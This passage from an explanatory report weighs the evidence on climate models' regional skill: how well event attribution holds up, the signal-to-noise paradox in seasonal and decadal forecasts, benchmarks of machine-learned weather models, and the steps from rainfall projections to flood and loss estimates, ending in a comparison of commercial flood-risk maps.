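The ratio does imply a forecast that can be checked. Suppose one team finds a ratio of 3 and another a ratio of 30 for the same event, after 1.2 °C of warming. If the extremes keep shifting in proportion to global temperature, another 0.5 °C should make the event 1.6 times as frequent by the first team's estimate and about 4 times as frequent by the second's. That warming would take about 19 years at the current rate, and the test would need data from many places at once. Even then, the test would not show whether greenhouse gases had caused the shift before the event.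 In the meantime, researchers rely on indirect checks.

### Whether the model gets the frequencies right

Bellprat, Guemas and colleagues (2019), in *Towards reliable extreme weather and climate event attribution*, tested whether climate models give calibrated probabilities, a property they call reliability, for one-in-five-year hot summers. They used 15 runs of a British model, HadGEM3-A, for 1960–2010, and sorted the years at each place into five groups by the model's probability of a hot summer. They compared that probability with the share of summers that were hot in each group, then squared the differences and averaged them. For example, if the model gave a 60% probability in each of ten years and four of those summers were hot, the difference is 0.2.

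At one location in Sudan, the observed temperature fell outside the range of the model's 15 runs far too often. The runs were too similar to one another, so the model's probabilities were overconfident. Reliability was low over much of central Africa and in some other regions. Neither combining four models nor using 100 runs of another model improved it, which suggests that the models or the experiments share a fault.

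Dividing the test's 51 years into five groups leaves about ten years in each, so at any one place the observed share could be off by 15 percentage points through chance alone. The record also contains about ten 1-in-5-year summers but most likely no 1-in-400-year storm, so a model that passes the test for ordinary hot summers may still be wrong about the events that cause disasters.

### How overconfidence inflates the human share

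Bellprat and Doblas-Reyes (2016), in *Attribution of extreme weather and climate events overestimated by unreliable climate simulations*, generated many artificial simulations whose reliability they could set. The less reliable the simulations were, the more they tended to overestimate the human contribution.

Suppose summer temperature in some region has a standard deviation of 1 °C, warming has raised the average by 1 °C, and the latest summer was 2 °C above the old average. A model simulates the old and new averages correctly but gives a standard deviation of only 0.7 °C.

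| | Real climate | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a summer today | 16% | 7.7% |
| Chance without warming | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Probability ratio | 7 | 36 |
| Fraction of attributable risk | 86% | 97% |

The narrow spread makes the summer look rarer in both climates, but it shrinks the smaller probability by a much larger factor, which raises the ratio. A model that warms too little lowers the ratio. With the right spread but only 0.5 °C of warming, the ratio in this example would fall from 7 to about 3.

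Bellprat and colleagues proposed a correction borrowed from weather forecasting. It splits each simulated temperature into the long-term trend, the year-to-year swings that all the runs share, and the scatter of each run around the average, and multiplies each part by its own factor. The factor for the trend is the observed trend divided by the simulated one. The factor for the shared swings depends on how well they match the observed swings. The factor for the scatter is then set so that the scatter accounts for the rest of the observed variation.

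Suppose observed summers vary by 0.6 °C around their trend, while the average of the runs varies by 0.5 °C and has a correlation of 0.6 with the observations. The method multiplies the shared swings by 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.72, which reduces them to 0.36 °C. Because variances add, the scatter has to be 0.48 °C for the total to be 0.6 °C. If the runs scatter by only 0.3 °C, the method multiplies that scatter by 1.6.

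In the uncorrected model, human influence accounted for almost all of the risk of a hot summer in Sudan. The correction widened the spread and lowered that share. The share also fell in many other regions, but it rose in some, including central Europe and Brazil. In the tropics most of the change came from correcting the yearly swings, and in the middle latitudes from correcting the trend. Results for summer rainfall were similar. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes noted that substantial human contributions to heatwaves remained after the correction, so the work is a reason to distrust some of the figures, but not the conclusion that warming makes heatwaves more likely.

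Bellprat and colleagues corrected the trend only in the runs with human influence, because there are no observations of a world without it. If a natural swing supplied part of the observed trend, the method attributes that part to people, and nobody can test whether this has happened. The researchers argue that this matters little in their case because the models used observed sea temperatures, which already contain the slow natural swings. That is reasonable for Sudan, but less so for places where winds can drift for decades with little influence from the sea. The method also cannot move a storm track that a model puts in the wrong place.

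### When methods and physics agree

A second check is to study the same event in different ways. Besides comparing probabilities, researchers can take the weather pattern as given and estimate how much warming added to it. For example, they can run a weather model of a storm with the extra heat and moisture removed. This method leaves out any change in how often the pattern occurs, which models handle worst. The climate scientist Davide Faranda compares recent events with similar weather patterns in mid-twentieth-century records, which needs no climate model.

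Attribution studies of the same event often give consistent results. *How do scientists know if climate change made a heat wave*, by Smiley, Singh and colleagues, reports that studies using different methods agreed that warming had increased the rainfall from Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, by roughly 20–38%. This agreement is good evidence that warming increased the rainfall but weaker evidence for the size of the increase, because the methods often share the same rainfall data and assumptions about moisture.

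Attribution was less straightforward for the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America. A 2025 comparison described by Wen (2026), in *美NASEM发布报告称“极端事件归因”科学领域快速发展*, found that some methods treated it as a once-in-1,000-years event and others as something to expect about every 50 years. World Weather Attribution had concluded that the heatwave would have been "virtually impossible" without warming. Michael Wehner, who works with the group, later admitted in PreventionWeb's *Record-shattering events spur advances in tying climate change to extreme weather* that its usual methods had not worked for such extreme heat. "We sort of kludged it," he said. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Attribution Science Uses Models to Uncover Climate Change’s Effects on Weather* puts the contribution of warming to that heatwave at about 1 °C. Both statements can be true, because an extra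 1 °C can push a heatwave beyond almost anything the old climate could produce. But a reader who hears only "virtually impossible" may think that warming supplied most of the heat.

Observations and models can also disagree outright. Nine named storms soaked Spain, Portugal and Morocco in early 2026. Down To Earth's *What led to extreme rain that deluged the Western Mediterranean* (2026) reported that measurements showed the heaviest rain had become more intense, but the models did not reproduce the trend. In France in 2019, observations and models agreed on the direction of change, and the twentyfold gap between their ratios probably reflects the mismatch in European heat trends described in the last section. If chance shifts in the winds supplied part of the observed trend, the observed ratio of 100 is too high, and if warming caused those shifts, the models' ratio of 5 is too low.

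The remaining check is to compare the results with physics. The 7% increase per degree from water vapour would make a storm 8.5% wetter after 1.2 °C of warming, which is well within the 3–19% found for the floods of 2021. But Zachariah and colleagues found places where short bursts of heavy rain seem to have become less likely. For the floods in New South Wales in May 2025, they explain this by the season and the location, on the edge of a region that is getting drier in the cooler months. The explanation is plausible, but the check is weaker if researchers accept results that fit the physics without question and look for special reasons only when the results don't fit.

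### The National Academies' ranking

In July 2026 the US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, published *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution*, a review by 14 experts. It reports that longer records, larger ensembles and better statistics have raised confidence in attributing some kinds of event since the previous review in 2016. One chart places each kind of event by how well scientists understand the effect of warming on it, and by how confidently they can attribute a single case. The table is based on the description of the chart in VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather* and adds the main physical reasons.

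| Event | Position | What helps or hinders attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme heat | Highest | Warming raises temperatures directly |
| Extreme cold; heavy rain over large areas | High | Close link to a warmer, moister atmosphere |
| Drought; tropical cyclones; wildfires | Middle | Winds, short records, and for fires also land management and ignition |
| Snow and ice storms; storms outside the tropics | Lower | Storm tracks, and a balance between more moisture and less cold |
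| Thunderstorms, tornadoes and hail | Lowest | Too small for global models; patchy records |

Scientists are less confident about any single event than about that kind of event in general, which explains some contradictory reports about hurricanes and fires. Eos, an Earth science news magazine, reported that the panel still has low confidence in attributing specific hurricanes and wildfires. In Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves*, the panel's chair, James Hurrell, listed the intensity of tropical storms and dangerous fire weather among the areas of high confidence. Researchers can say fairly confidently that warming made a hot, dry week hotter and drier. Whether a particular fire would have started and spread without warming also depends on things like a dropped cigarette and the state of the forest.

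The types of event that can be attributed with the most and least confidence have barely changed in ten years. The 2016 National Academies report also ranked heat and cold first, and reported little or no confidence in attributing severe thunderstorms.

Confidence is lower in the Global South, where records are often short and models perform worse. *Flood impacts in Assam driven by high exposure and structural vulnerability* (World Weather Attribution, 2026) examined floods in north-east India in the summer of 2026. Its best estimate from observations was no trend in heavy rain, and its models showed no material effect of warming. But the region has few gauges and the models simulate its rain poorly, so the team could not rule out an increase or a decrease. A finding of no detectable effect is therefore much weaker evidence that warming had no effect in Assam than it would be in Germany.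 In a press release on that summer's floods in West Africa, World Weather Attribution (2026) likewise acknowledged that its models have limited skill there.

For such regions, the panel recommends filling gaps in the observations, including with unconventional sources of data, and training local researchers and giving them guides to the models. It also recommends that scientists develop studies with local experts. New gauges will help slowly, because they cannot fill gaps in past rainfall records. More generally, the panel recommends global models with finer grids, several methods for each event, and shared standards. It also asks groups that publish within days to submit their work for peer review from time to time.

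### How the definition changes the answer

Critics object that researchers can choose how to define an event after seeing it, and the choice does change the ratio. World Weather Attribution estimated in *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) that daytime heat like that of the June 2026 European heatwave would have been about 10 times less likely in the climate of 2003, and the night-time heat more than 100 times less likely. Yet the nights had warmed by only about 1.3 °C, compared with 2 °C for the days. Night temperatures presumably vary less from year to year, so a smaller shift changes the odds more.

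Averaging over a larger area has a similar effect. Suppose warming adds 1.5 °C to the hottest days everywhere, and the Gumbel scale is 1 °C for one city but 0.6 °C for the whole country because local fluctuations partly cancel in the average. The ratio is then about 4.5 for the city and 12 for the country.

One reply is that applying the same published protocol each time leaves less room to search for a dramatic figure. A better reply, in practice, is to report the change in the event's size as well as the ratio. In the example, the heatwave is 1.5 °C hotter under either definition. Neither reply deals with the choice of which events to study. Researchers pick events that did damage, and they study events in rich countries more often, as *The global costs of extreme weather that are attributable to climate change* points out. The number of published studies is therefore a poor guide to how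 the world's weather has changed.

### Whether the models are good enough

Model errors may bias attribution in either direction. The studies by Bellprat and his colleagues suggest that attribution often overstates the human share, but the climate scientist Michael Mann thinks it understates that share for long summer extremes. In *Comments on National Academy of Sciences Report on Climate Change* (2026), he describes how large waves in the jet stream grow and stay in place, which can hold a heatwave or a rainy spell over one region. He and his colleagues found that such episodes have increased from about one a summer to about three over the past half century. Current models mostly fail to simulate them, so he argues that standard attribution estimates are almost certainly too low.

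The National Academies panel judged that nobody has yet definitively linked this increase to warming, and Mann considers that judgment too cautious. His argument would be stronger if a model that can simulate the waves showed them becoming more frequent as greenhouse gases rise. Without such a model, the case rests on the observed increase and a theory of why it should happen.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, defends climate models by citing their strong record on global warming. As earlier sections explain, that record is weak evidence that they can simulate one region's storms. Testing the models against the region and type of event being studied is a better defence, and World Weather Attribution does this before using them. In West Africa, this testing leaves researchers with few good models to choose from.

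### Attribution in court

American cities and states have filed dozens of lawsuits against fossil fuel companies over damage from extreme weather. One wrongful-death case concerns the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, which killed more than 1,400 people. On the day the National Academies panel first met, Roger Pielke Jr., of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, accused the project of "stealth advocacy in support of climate litigation". In April 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) questioned the objectivity of panel members with links to nonprofit groups. Hurrell replied that the report reflects the consensus of the whole panel. The report makes no recommendation about how courts should use attribution. Researchers' motives are a fair reason to check their work closely, but the indirect checks are the same no matter who calculated the ratio, and an overstated ratio can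 pass them.

An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The National Academy of Sciences endorses the impossible* (2026), objects that scientists cannot definitively attribute any single event. That is true if attribution means proving that the event would not have happened without warming. Friederike Otto, co-founder of World Weather Attribution, compares attributing an event to warming with saying that smoking causes cancer, which also means that the cause greatly raises the odds.

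How much proof to require is a legal question. *Climate change attribution and legal contexts* warns against demanding a complete numerical chain from global emissions to local damage, since that would exclude nearly all published attribution studies, most of which cover only the weather and not the damage. It argues that several lines of evidence can be strong together even if each is weak alone. A simpler standard would be whether warming more than doubled the odds of the event, which would make the human share of the risk larger than half. The French heatwave of 2019 would meet this standard even at the low end of the estimates, but the floods of July 2021 might not, because estimates of how much warming multiplied their odds range from 1.2 to 9.

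## Seasonal and decadal forecasts that can be scored

Forecasters can soon check a prediction of tomorrow's rain or next winter's storms against observations. They can't check a projection for 2060 until 2060, and nobody can observe the world without warming that an attribution study needs for comparison. The models used for the shorter forecasts simulate the same atmosphere as those used for projections, and some are versions of the same programs. The record of these forecasts is by far the largest body of evidence on how well models predict regional weather, though only some of it is relevant to projections for 2060.

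### Skill from one day to five years

The lead time of a forecast is the time between its start and the weather it describes. At lead times of hours, forecasters can collect thousands of outcomes in a season. Sener, Avati and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion*, tested FitzRoy, Apple's rain forecasting system for the United States, on forecasts from August 2024 onwards, after its training data ended. At lead times up to 24 hours, it matched or beat the systems of the American and European weather services on nearly every measure. Its probabilities were also well calibrated, and each point in that check was based on at least 1,000 forecasts. Collecting 1,000 separate 20-year averages of rainfall for one valley would take 20,000 years.

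Beyond about two weeks, forecasters predict averages over a month or longer. They often score them with a correlation, which is 1 if forecasts and outcomes rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. Compared with forecasting the long-term average every time, a forecast with a correlation of r can reduce the typical error by at most

1 − √(1 − r²)

so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only 13%. For a map, the comparison is with forecasting the same change everywhere.

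The table combines scores from three sources. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2025) gives a score for the seasonal system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Seasonal Predictions of the Winter North Atlantic Oscillation* (Comer, Scaife and colleagues, 2026) tests the system of the Met Office, Britain's weather service. Both results are for the North Atlantic Oscillation, the difference in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland, which affects how many winter storms reach northern Europe. The other scores come from the *Global Annual to Decadal Climate Update* (2026), in which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) compares its earlier forecast maps with the observed ones.

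| Forecast | Lead time | Correlation | Largest possible cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Oscillation, ECMWF, 20 winters | Months | 0.25 | 3% |
| North Atlantic Oscillation, Met Office, 23 winters | Months | 0.44 | 10% |
| The same, only the 11 winters with the strongest El Niño or La Niña | Months | 0.72 | 31% |
| Temperature map, 2025 | One year | 0.62 | 22% |
| Rainfall map, 2025 | One year | 0.50 | 13% |
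| Temperature map, 2021–2025 | Five years | 0.79 | 39% |
| Rainfall map, 2021–2025 | Five years | 0.38 | 8% |

Temperature forecasts score higher over five years than over one. Averaging over five years removes much of the weather, and warming is now large enough to affect the regional pattern of temperatures, with the Arctic and the continents warming most. A forecaster who extended that pattern would also have scored well, so the score of 0.79 is weak evidence that starting from the observed state of the oceans helped.

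The rainfall forecast for 2021–2025 scored lower than the one for 2025. Some of the skill for 2025 came from El Niño and La Niña, which shift rainfall around the Pacific and Indian Oceans. WMO rates forecasts of El Niño as medium in skill a year ahead and low two years ahead, so a five-year forecast gets little help from them. But this comparison uses only one map for each period, and the next pair could easily reverse the order. Both rainfall forecasts also missed some large regional changes. The dry conditions in the Amazon in 2025 and the wet conditions in East Asia over 2021–2025 fell outside the forecasts' 90% ranges.

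Five-year forecasts for one region are much harder to score than forecasts for whole maps. WMO gives a 77% chance of above-average winter rain in south-eastern Europe over 2026–2030, but rates its forecasts for the region as low skill, meaning a correlation between 0.2 and 0.4. The skill estimate comes from hindcasts for 1960–2018, which contain only about 12 separate five-year periods. With 12 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be distinguished from zero, so the forecasts for this region may have no skill.

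### The signal-to-noise paradox

If a model is right, the real world should be statistically like another run of it. The average of an ensemble of runs should then predict a real winter about as well as it predicts a winter in one of those runs. Over the North Atlantic, it predicts real winters better than it predicts winters in its own runs, which climate scientists call the signal-to-noise paradox.

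Comer and colleagues used 132 forecast runs for each of 23 winters, from 1993–94 to 2015–16. The average of the runs had a correlation of 0.44 with the real North Atlantic Oscillation, and they estimated that infinitely many runs would have raised it to 0.46. The average's correlation with single runs was only 0.31. The ratio of 0.46 to 0.31 is about 1.5, and in a perfect model it would be 1.

They then worked out which part of the model was at fault. Each simulated winter is the sum of a signal, which all the runs for that winter share, and noise, which differs from run to run. The signal had a standard deviation of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa, a unit of air pressure) and the noise 7.5 hPa. Because variances add, the total standard deviation was 7.9 hPa. Raising the correlation within the model to 0.46 would require either increasing the signal to 3.9 hPa or reducing the noise to 4.9 hPa. The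 larger signal would bring the total to 8.5 hPa, which is compatible with observations, while the smaller noise would bring it to 5.5 hPa, far less than real winters vary. So the model's signal is probably too weak.

A weak signal also helps explain why seasonal forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation seemed to have no skill for many years. Averaging N runs leaves noise of 7.5/√N hPa. With nine runs the noise is 2.5 hPa, as large as the signal, and with 50 runs it falls to 1.1 hPa.

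The mismatch seems to be larger over decades. Smith and colleagues (2020) assessed decade-long forecasts for the past six decades in *North Atlantic climate far more predictable than models imply*, using 169 runs from each of 46 start dates. The models underestimated the predictable part of the North Atlantic Oscillation by about a factor of ten, yet the average of the runs still followed the real ups and downs. According to NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, the team improved the forecasts by first adjusting the size of the predicted variations to match the observed ones. They then used the runs whose North Atlantic Oscillation was closest to the adjusted forecast to predict winter conditions in Europe and eastern North America.

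### Possible causes, including chance

*The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts* (Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where nearly 40 specialists agreed that the paradox remained unsolved after a decade of debate. Many models respond too weakly to the tropics. In *Signal-to-noise errors in early winter Euro-Atlantic predictions*, O'Reilly (2025) found this weak response to El Niño across 16 seasonal forecasting systems. Storms in the models may also do too little to reinforce the jet stream that steers them. Coarse grid cells could cause both faults, as well as errors in how the ocean and the air affect each other.

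Strommen and Palmer (2019), in *Signal and noise in regime systems*, propose instead that the winter atmosphere tends to settle into a few preferred patterns, and that models leave these patterns too easily. The models' noise would then be too strong, rather than their signal too weak. Comer and colleagues think this explanation is unnecessary, because they found that strengthening the signal alone is enough to match the observations.

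Alternatively, the paradox may be an artifact of having only 20 or so winters. When Comer and colleagues resampled their 23 winters, the 95% range for the correlation of 0.44 was 0.06 to 0.74, and the paradox disappeared in 21% of the resampled sets. Telling a correlation of 0.46 from one of 0.31 takes about 350 winters by the same rule as for trends (3.3 standard errors).

They found stronger evidence in the 11 winters with an active El Niño or La Niña, where over 99% of the resampled sets showed the paradox. That figure is probably too high, because resampling so few winters tends to understate the uncertainty. The correlation of 0.72 has an uncertainty range of 0.21 to 0.92 under the standard formula, which includes the model's own value for those years.

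Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, had far more forecasts because they looked only a few weeks ahead. In forecasts of days 16 to 45, the ratio for winter was about 1.5 (95% range 1.1 to 1.9) across 80 start dates in 2001–2020, but about 1 across 3,120 start dates from 1959 to 2023. The longer set used a coarser version of the model, but that version also gave about 1.5 for 2001–2020, so the coarser resolution does not explain the difference. A permanent fault in the model should have become clearer with more data. Either the short period was unusual by chance, or the atmosphere was more predictable in some decades than in others. Weisheimer and colleagues also report that the paradox appears in the late twentieth century but not in mid-century, and that a few winters account for most of it.

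These results weaken the case for a model error in monthly forecasts, but the question remains open for forecasts of whole winters or decades. In *Development of the signal-to-noise paradox in subseasonal forecasting models*, Garfinkel and Domeisen found the paradox only after the first two weeks of forecasts, so it may grow with lead time.

Part of the confusion comes from how researchers calculate the ratio. *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components* (Roberts, 2026) shows that the original formula gives too low a ratio when the ensemble is small. At the Met Office model's correlation of 0.31, the formula would give about 0.8 with ten runs and 1.3 with 50 for a true ratio of 1.5. Small ensembles could therefore have hidden the paradox in earlier studies. Roberts and Vitart used a corrected formula, so this bias can't explain why the paradox disappeared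 in their study.

### What a weak signal would do to regional ranges

Adam Scaife and Doug Smith warned in a 2018 review, quoted in Smith's (2020) workshop slides, that estimates of internal variability in regional climate may be too large and estimates of forced signals too small. If so, large ensembles overestimate the role of chance around the North Atlantic.

In the valley where the model's forced response is 4% more rain and the standard error from chance is 4.7 points, the 90% range is −4% to +12% and the chance of a drier outcome is 20%. If the real ratio of signal to noise is 1.5 times the model's, that chance falls to 10%, but the range depends on whether the model's signal is too weak or its noise too strong. If the signal is too weak, the real forced response is 6% and the range is −2% to +14%. If the noise is too strong, the forced response stays at 4% and the range narrows to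 −1% to +9%. An engineer designing for the upper end would therefore plan for 14% more rain in the first case and 9% in the second.

If the model was right, a planner who applied such a correction would wrongly halve the stated risk of drying. The correction also assumes that a model's response to greenhouse gases is too weak by the same factor as its response to El Niño, which nobody has shown.

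Some researchers have applied it to projections anyway. *Mitigation needed to avoid unprecedented multi-decadal North Atlantic Oscillation magnitude* (2025) finds that, after allowing for the paradox, high emissions would push the North Atlantic Oscillation to unprecedented levels, which would bring northern Europe wetter winters. The projected change would fit the observed strengthening of the winter jet over the North Atlantic, though slow natural swings missing from the models could also explain the strengthening.

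Winters in Eurasia similarly cooled between 1990 and 2014, although climate models simulate warming. Dunstone, Li and colleagues linked the cooling in Siberia to changes in the winds over the north-east Atlantic. Seasonal forecasts predicted these winds with some skill, but the predicted signals were too weak. This is evidence that part of the cooling was predictable from one year to the next, but it doesn't show that greenhouse gases or melting ice caused it.

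The same fault would distort event attribution. The models would be underconfident around the North Atlantic, whereas Bellprat and colleagues found overconfidence in Sudan, so a correction that suits one region could make estimates worse in the other.

### Models that learn from past weather

Machine-learned weather models such as FitzRoy find statistical patterns in past data instead of solving physics equations. Several now match or beat physics-based models at short lead times, and each new season provides another test.

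There is less evidence at seasonal lead times. The GenCast study ran Google DeepMind's GenCast, which was built for forecasts of up to about two weeks, through whole winters. Its forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation had a correlation of 0.37 with observations, compared with 0.25 for ECMWF's system. With 20 winters, each figure has a standard error of about 0.24, so the difference could be due to chance. GenCast's signal was also too weak, even though it learned from a reconstruction of real weather. This is slight evidence against the idea that the approximate formulas in physics-based models cause the paradox.

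None of these scores shows how a learned model behaves in a climate warmer than the one it was trained on. FitzRoy forecast the Missouri floods of July 2026 about 18 to 20 hours ahead, two years after its training data ended. But the world warms by only about 0.05 °C in two years, and it will probably warm by about another 1 °C by 2060.

*CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues, 2026) tested machine-learning models that add local detail to coarse climate projections. No observations of 2041–2060 exist, so it used a physics-based regional model's simulation of those years as a stand-in for reality. Thirteen institutions entered 40 versions of their models for the European Alps, New Zealand and southern Africa. Each was trained on simulated weather either for 1961–1980 alone or for those years plus 2080–2099. The organisers withheld the regional model's results for the test years.

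| Change from 1981–2000 to 2041–2060 | Physics-based model | Learned from 1961–1980 only | Learned from 1961–1980 and 2080–2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day of the year | +2.3 to +2.7 °C | Mostly +1.5 to +2.0 °C | Mostly within 0.1–0.3 °C of the physics-based model |
| Wettest day of the year | +7 to +18% | Mostly +2 to +8% | About 5 points higher, but mostly still too low |

The shortfall for rain would matter to the engineer with the storm drain. The 96 mm day that now comes once in 100 years will come about once in 24 years if the town's wettest days get 18% wetter, but about once in 49 years if they get 8% wetter.

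Training the learned model on a simulated future removes most of its error for heat, but its projections then depend on the physics-based model that produced the simulation. If the physics-based model puts the storm track in the wrong place, a learned model that copies it exactly will repeat the mistake and still get a perfect score. The test also used the same global model for training and scoring, and Rampal and colleagues expect larger errors when the learned models take their input directly from global models.

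The advantage of learned models is speed. One added local detail to more than 15,000 simulated years in under a day on a single chip. Researchers can use runs on that scale to measure how much chance contributes to local extremes, if the global model simulates internal variability correctly.

### Ten-day skill and the climate of 2060

A good record of ten-day forecasts is evidence that a model, given a known starting point, simulates fronts, clouds and storms well, which it must also do for climate projections. But the record provides almost no evidence about the model's climate sensitivity. At 0.27 °C per decade, the world warms by 0.0007 °C in ten days, so a model with twice the right sensitivity would get the same score.

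We can learn more about a model from the average error of thousands of forecasts than from the score of any one. Suppose a model's clouds let in 1 W/m² too much sunlight. That could warm the air by about 0.09 °C in ten days. Other errors would hide this warming in a single forecast, but it would be visible in the average. However, this tests only how well the model simulates clouds in today's climate, and climate sensitivity depends on how clouds change as the planet warms.

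A ten-day forecast also starts from the measured positions of the jet stream and the storm track, and the model has only a few days to move them. In a projection, the position of the storm track comes from the model itself. Good ten-day forecasts for a valley are therefore evidence that the model correctly simulates how much rain a given wind brings, but most of the uncertainty about the valley's rain in 2060 comes from how often that wind will blow.

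Seasonal forecasts partly test a model's long-term wind projections, because they depend on how winds respond to changes in ocean temperature. A model that responds too weakly to El Niño may also respond wrongly to a lasting change in the temperature contrast across the tropical Pacific. But greenhouse gases also warm the land, the Arctic and the upper air, and El Niño is a poor guide to those effects. Good seasonal forecasts are therefore only modest support for a model's projected winds, though poor ones are a good reason to doubt them.

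The benchmark also shows that a model's good record in one climate can be misleading about its performance in another. Among models trained only on 1961–1980, the temperature ranking for 1981–2000 was a poor guide to the ranking for 2041–2060. The rainfall ranking held up much better, but some of the top-ranked models still underestimated the increase in the heaviest rain.

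## From local weather to local damage

Heavy rain causes river flood damage only if the river overflows and the water reaches something valuable. An impact forecast predicts harm or cost rather than weather, so it adds several steps to a rainfall projection. *A Risk Professional's Guide to Physical Risk Assessments* (GARP, 2025), a comparison of commercial forecasts by the Global Association of Risk Professionals, separates the hazard (such as the depth of the floodwater) from the exposure (the homes in its path) and the vulnerability (how easily those homes are damaged). An impact forecast must also account for flood defences and the price of repairs. A harvest forecast similarly depends on how the crop responds to a dry month, whether the farmer can irrigate and what grain sells for. Kelly (2026) describes how modelling choices compound from one step to the next.

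### Why rivers change more than rain

Suppose a river basin receives 800 mm of rain a year, of which 400 mm evaporates and 400 mm reaches the river. If rain increases by 10%, or 80 mm, and evaporation stays the same, the flow rises by 20%, to 480 mm. The elasticity of river flow, its percentage change for each 1% change in rain, is then 2. Drier basins usually have higher elasticities because a smaller share of their rain reaches the river.

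Across 1,337 American river basins, a 1% change in rain changes the flow by 1.5 to 2.5%. The change in flow ranges from 1 to 3% in a sample of 500 basins around the world, and the median is 1.2% across more than 7,000 basins in Europe. *Climate-driven trends in the streamflow records of a reference hydrologic network* (2020) estimates that a 7.4% fall in yearly rain could cut the flow of two rivers in southern Spain by more than 15%, or about 2% for each 1% of rain lost.

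In the valley from the pattern-scaling example, rain should increase by 4%, with a standard deviation of 8.2% and a 90% range of −9% to +17%. With an elasticity of 2, the flow should increase by 8%, with a standard deviation of 16.4% and a 90% range of −19% to +35%. An elasticity of 1.2 would lower the standard deviation of the flow to 9.8%, and an elasticity of 3 would raise it to 24.6%.

Hydrologists can estimate a river's elasticity from past wet and dry years, so this step is easier to check than the rainfall projection. But the estimate may not hold in a warmer climate, where more water evaporates. In the two Spanish basins, a shift in the timing of winter rain could also change the flow by almost 23%, more than the drop in the yearly total.

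### What a levee does to the odds

Floods come from the highest flows of the year. Suppose the valley's yearly peaks follow a Gumbel curve with a most common value of 500 cubic metres per second and a scale of 125. A levee that can contain 1,075 cubic metres per second would then overflow about once in 100 years. This example assumes that the peaks change by the same percentage as the yearly flow, though real peaks depend more on a few days of heavy rain and on how wet the soil already is.

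| Change in peak flows | Chance per year that the river tops the levee | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| −19% | 1 in 750 | 4% |
| None | 1 in 100 | 26% |
| +8% | 1 in 53 | 43% |
| +35% | 1 in 11 | 94% |

Peak flows at the top of the range are 1.7 times those at the bottom, but the river is about 67 times as likely to spill over the levee. The central estimate alone gives a flood chance of about 1 in 53 a year. Averaged over the whole range of uncertainty, the chance is about 1 in 35, because an increase in flow adds more to the risk than an equal decrease removes.

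The cost of a flood is also uncertain. *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026) compares three models of flood damage in Florida. For an inland flood 15 feet (4.6 metres) deep, the assumed loss is 57% of a building's value in one model, 72% in another and 74% in the third. The damage will also depend on whether the town has raised the levee or built a thousand new homes behind it by 2060.

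### Why past losses are poor test data

Damage forecasts are hard to check against past damage because coasts have been built up. A hurricane that crossed empty coast in 1926 might hit a city today, so recorded losses would have grown even if the storms had not changed. Researchers try to correct for this with normalisation, which multiplies each old loss by the growth in prices, wealth per person and population since then. If a storm did $100 million of damage in 1950, and prices have since risen tenfold, wealth per person threefold and the local population fourfold, the normalised loss is $12 billion.

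Weinkle et al. (2018) normalised the losses from 197 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 1900 and 2017. The normalised losses totalled about $2 trillion, or just under $17 billion a year, and showed no trend. The number and strength of hurricanes at landfall also showed no trend over the period. Roger Pielke Jr., a co-author, treats such agreement between losses and storms as the test of a good normalisation. The test is reasonable, but losses that pass it add little independent evidence about whether storms are getting worse.

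Grinsted, Ditlevsen and Madsen (2015), in *Trends in normalized US hurricane damages*, object that a straight-line fit is unsuitable because a few enormous storms dominate the losses. Their own analysis found a strong climate trend in normalised damage. Their objection is sound. If yearly losses have a standard deviation of twice their average, which is plausible for hurricanes, a straight-line fit would need about 170 years of data to detect even a trend that doubled losses in a century. Finding no trend over 118 years is therefore weak evidence that warming has had no effect. After Hurricane Ian hit Florida in 2022, Pielke reported in *Pielke's Weekly Memo 19* that the trend since 1900 had changed sign for the first time since he began tracking it.

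Normalisation also doesn't account for stronger buildings and better drains, which reduce modern losses and can hide a real increase in the hazard. However, an old storm that hit an empty coast left no loss to multiply, so the adjusted record understates early damage and can create a false upward trend.

Another dispute concerns the US government's list of disasters that cost at least $1 billion. The list has 27 entries for 2024, three times the yearly average since 1980, according to GARP. Some of that increase comes from economic growth, because a storm of the same strength now hits more property and is more likely to reach the threshold. Pielke found that disasters on the list were getting cheaper relative to the economy. Economics from the Top Down's *Roger Pielke Jr.'s Appallingly Bad Analysis of Billion Dollar Disasters* (2025) attributes this result to the threshold and to conflicting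 price indexes. If the economy triples, a $1 billion disaster shrinks from, say, 0.01% of GDP to 0.003%. The list then includes disasters that would once have been too small relative to GDP, which lowers the average. The list is poor evidence for either side unless researchers correct for the threshold.

### Different models, same addresses

Banks, insurers and home buyers can now get flood and fire scores for single buildings, and several studies have checked whether these scores agree. Schubert, Mach and Sanders compared flood maps of Los Angeles County from First Street, an American company that scores individual homes, with maps from their own model (*National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management*). Chegwidden, Koerth and Freeman asked nine companies for scores at 342 addresses, but only Jupiter Intelligence and XDI supplied them (*Climate risk companies don't always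 agree*, 2024). GARP sent 13 companies a list of 100 properties. Steinberg gave seven companies an invented portfolio that included a toll road near Paris (*Why Vendors Disagree*, 2026).

| Comparison | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schubert and colleagues: flood with a 1% yearly chance | 1.77 million land parcels | Models agreed on 24% of the combined flood zone |
| The same, 5% yearly chance | 1.77 million land parcels | Agreed on 16% |
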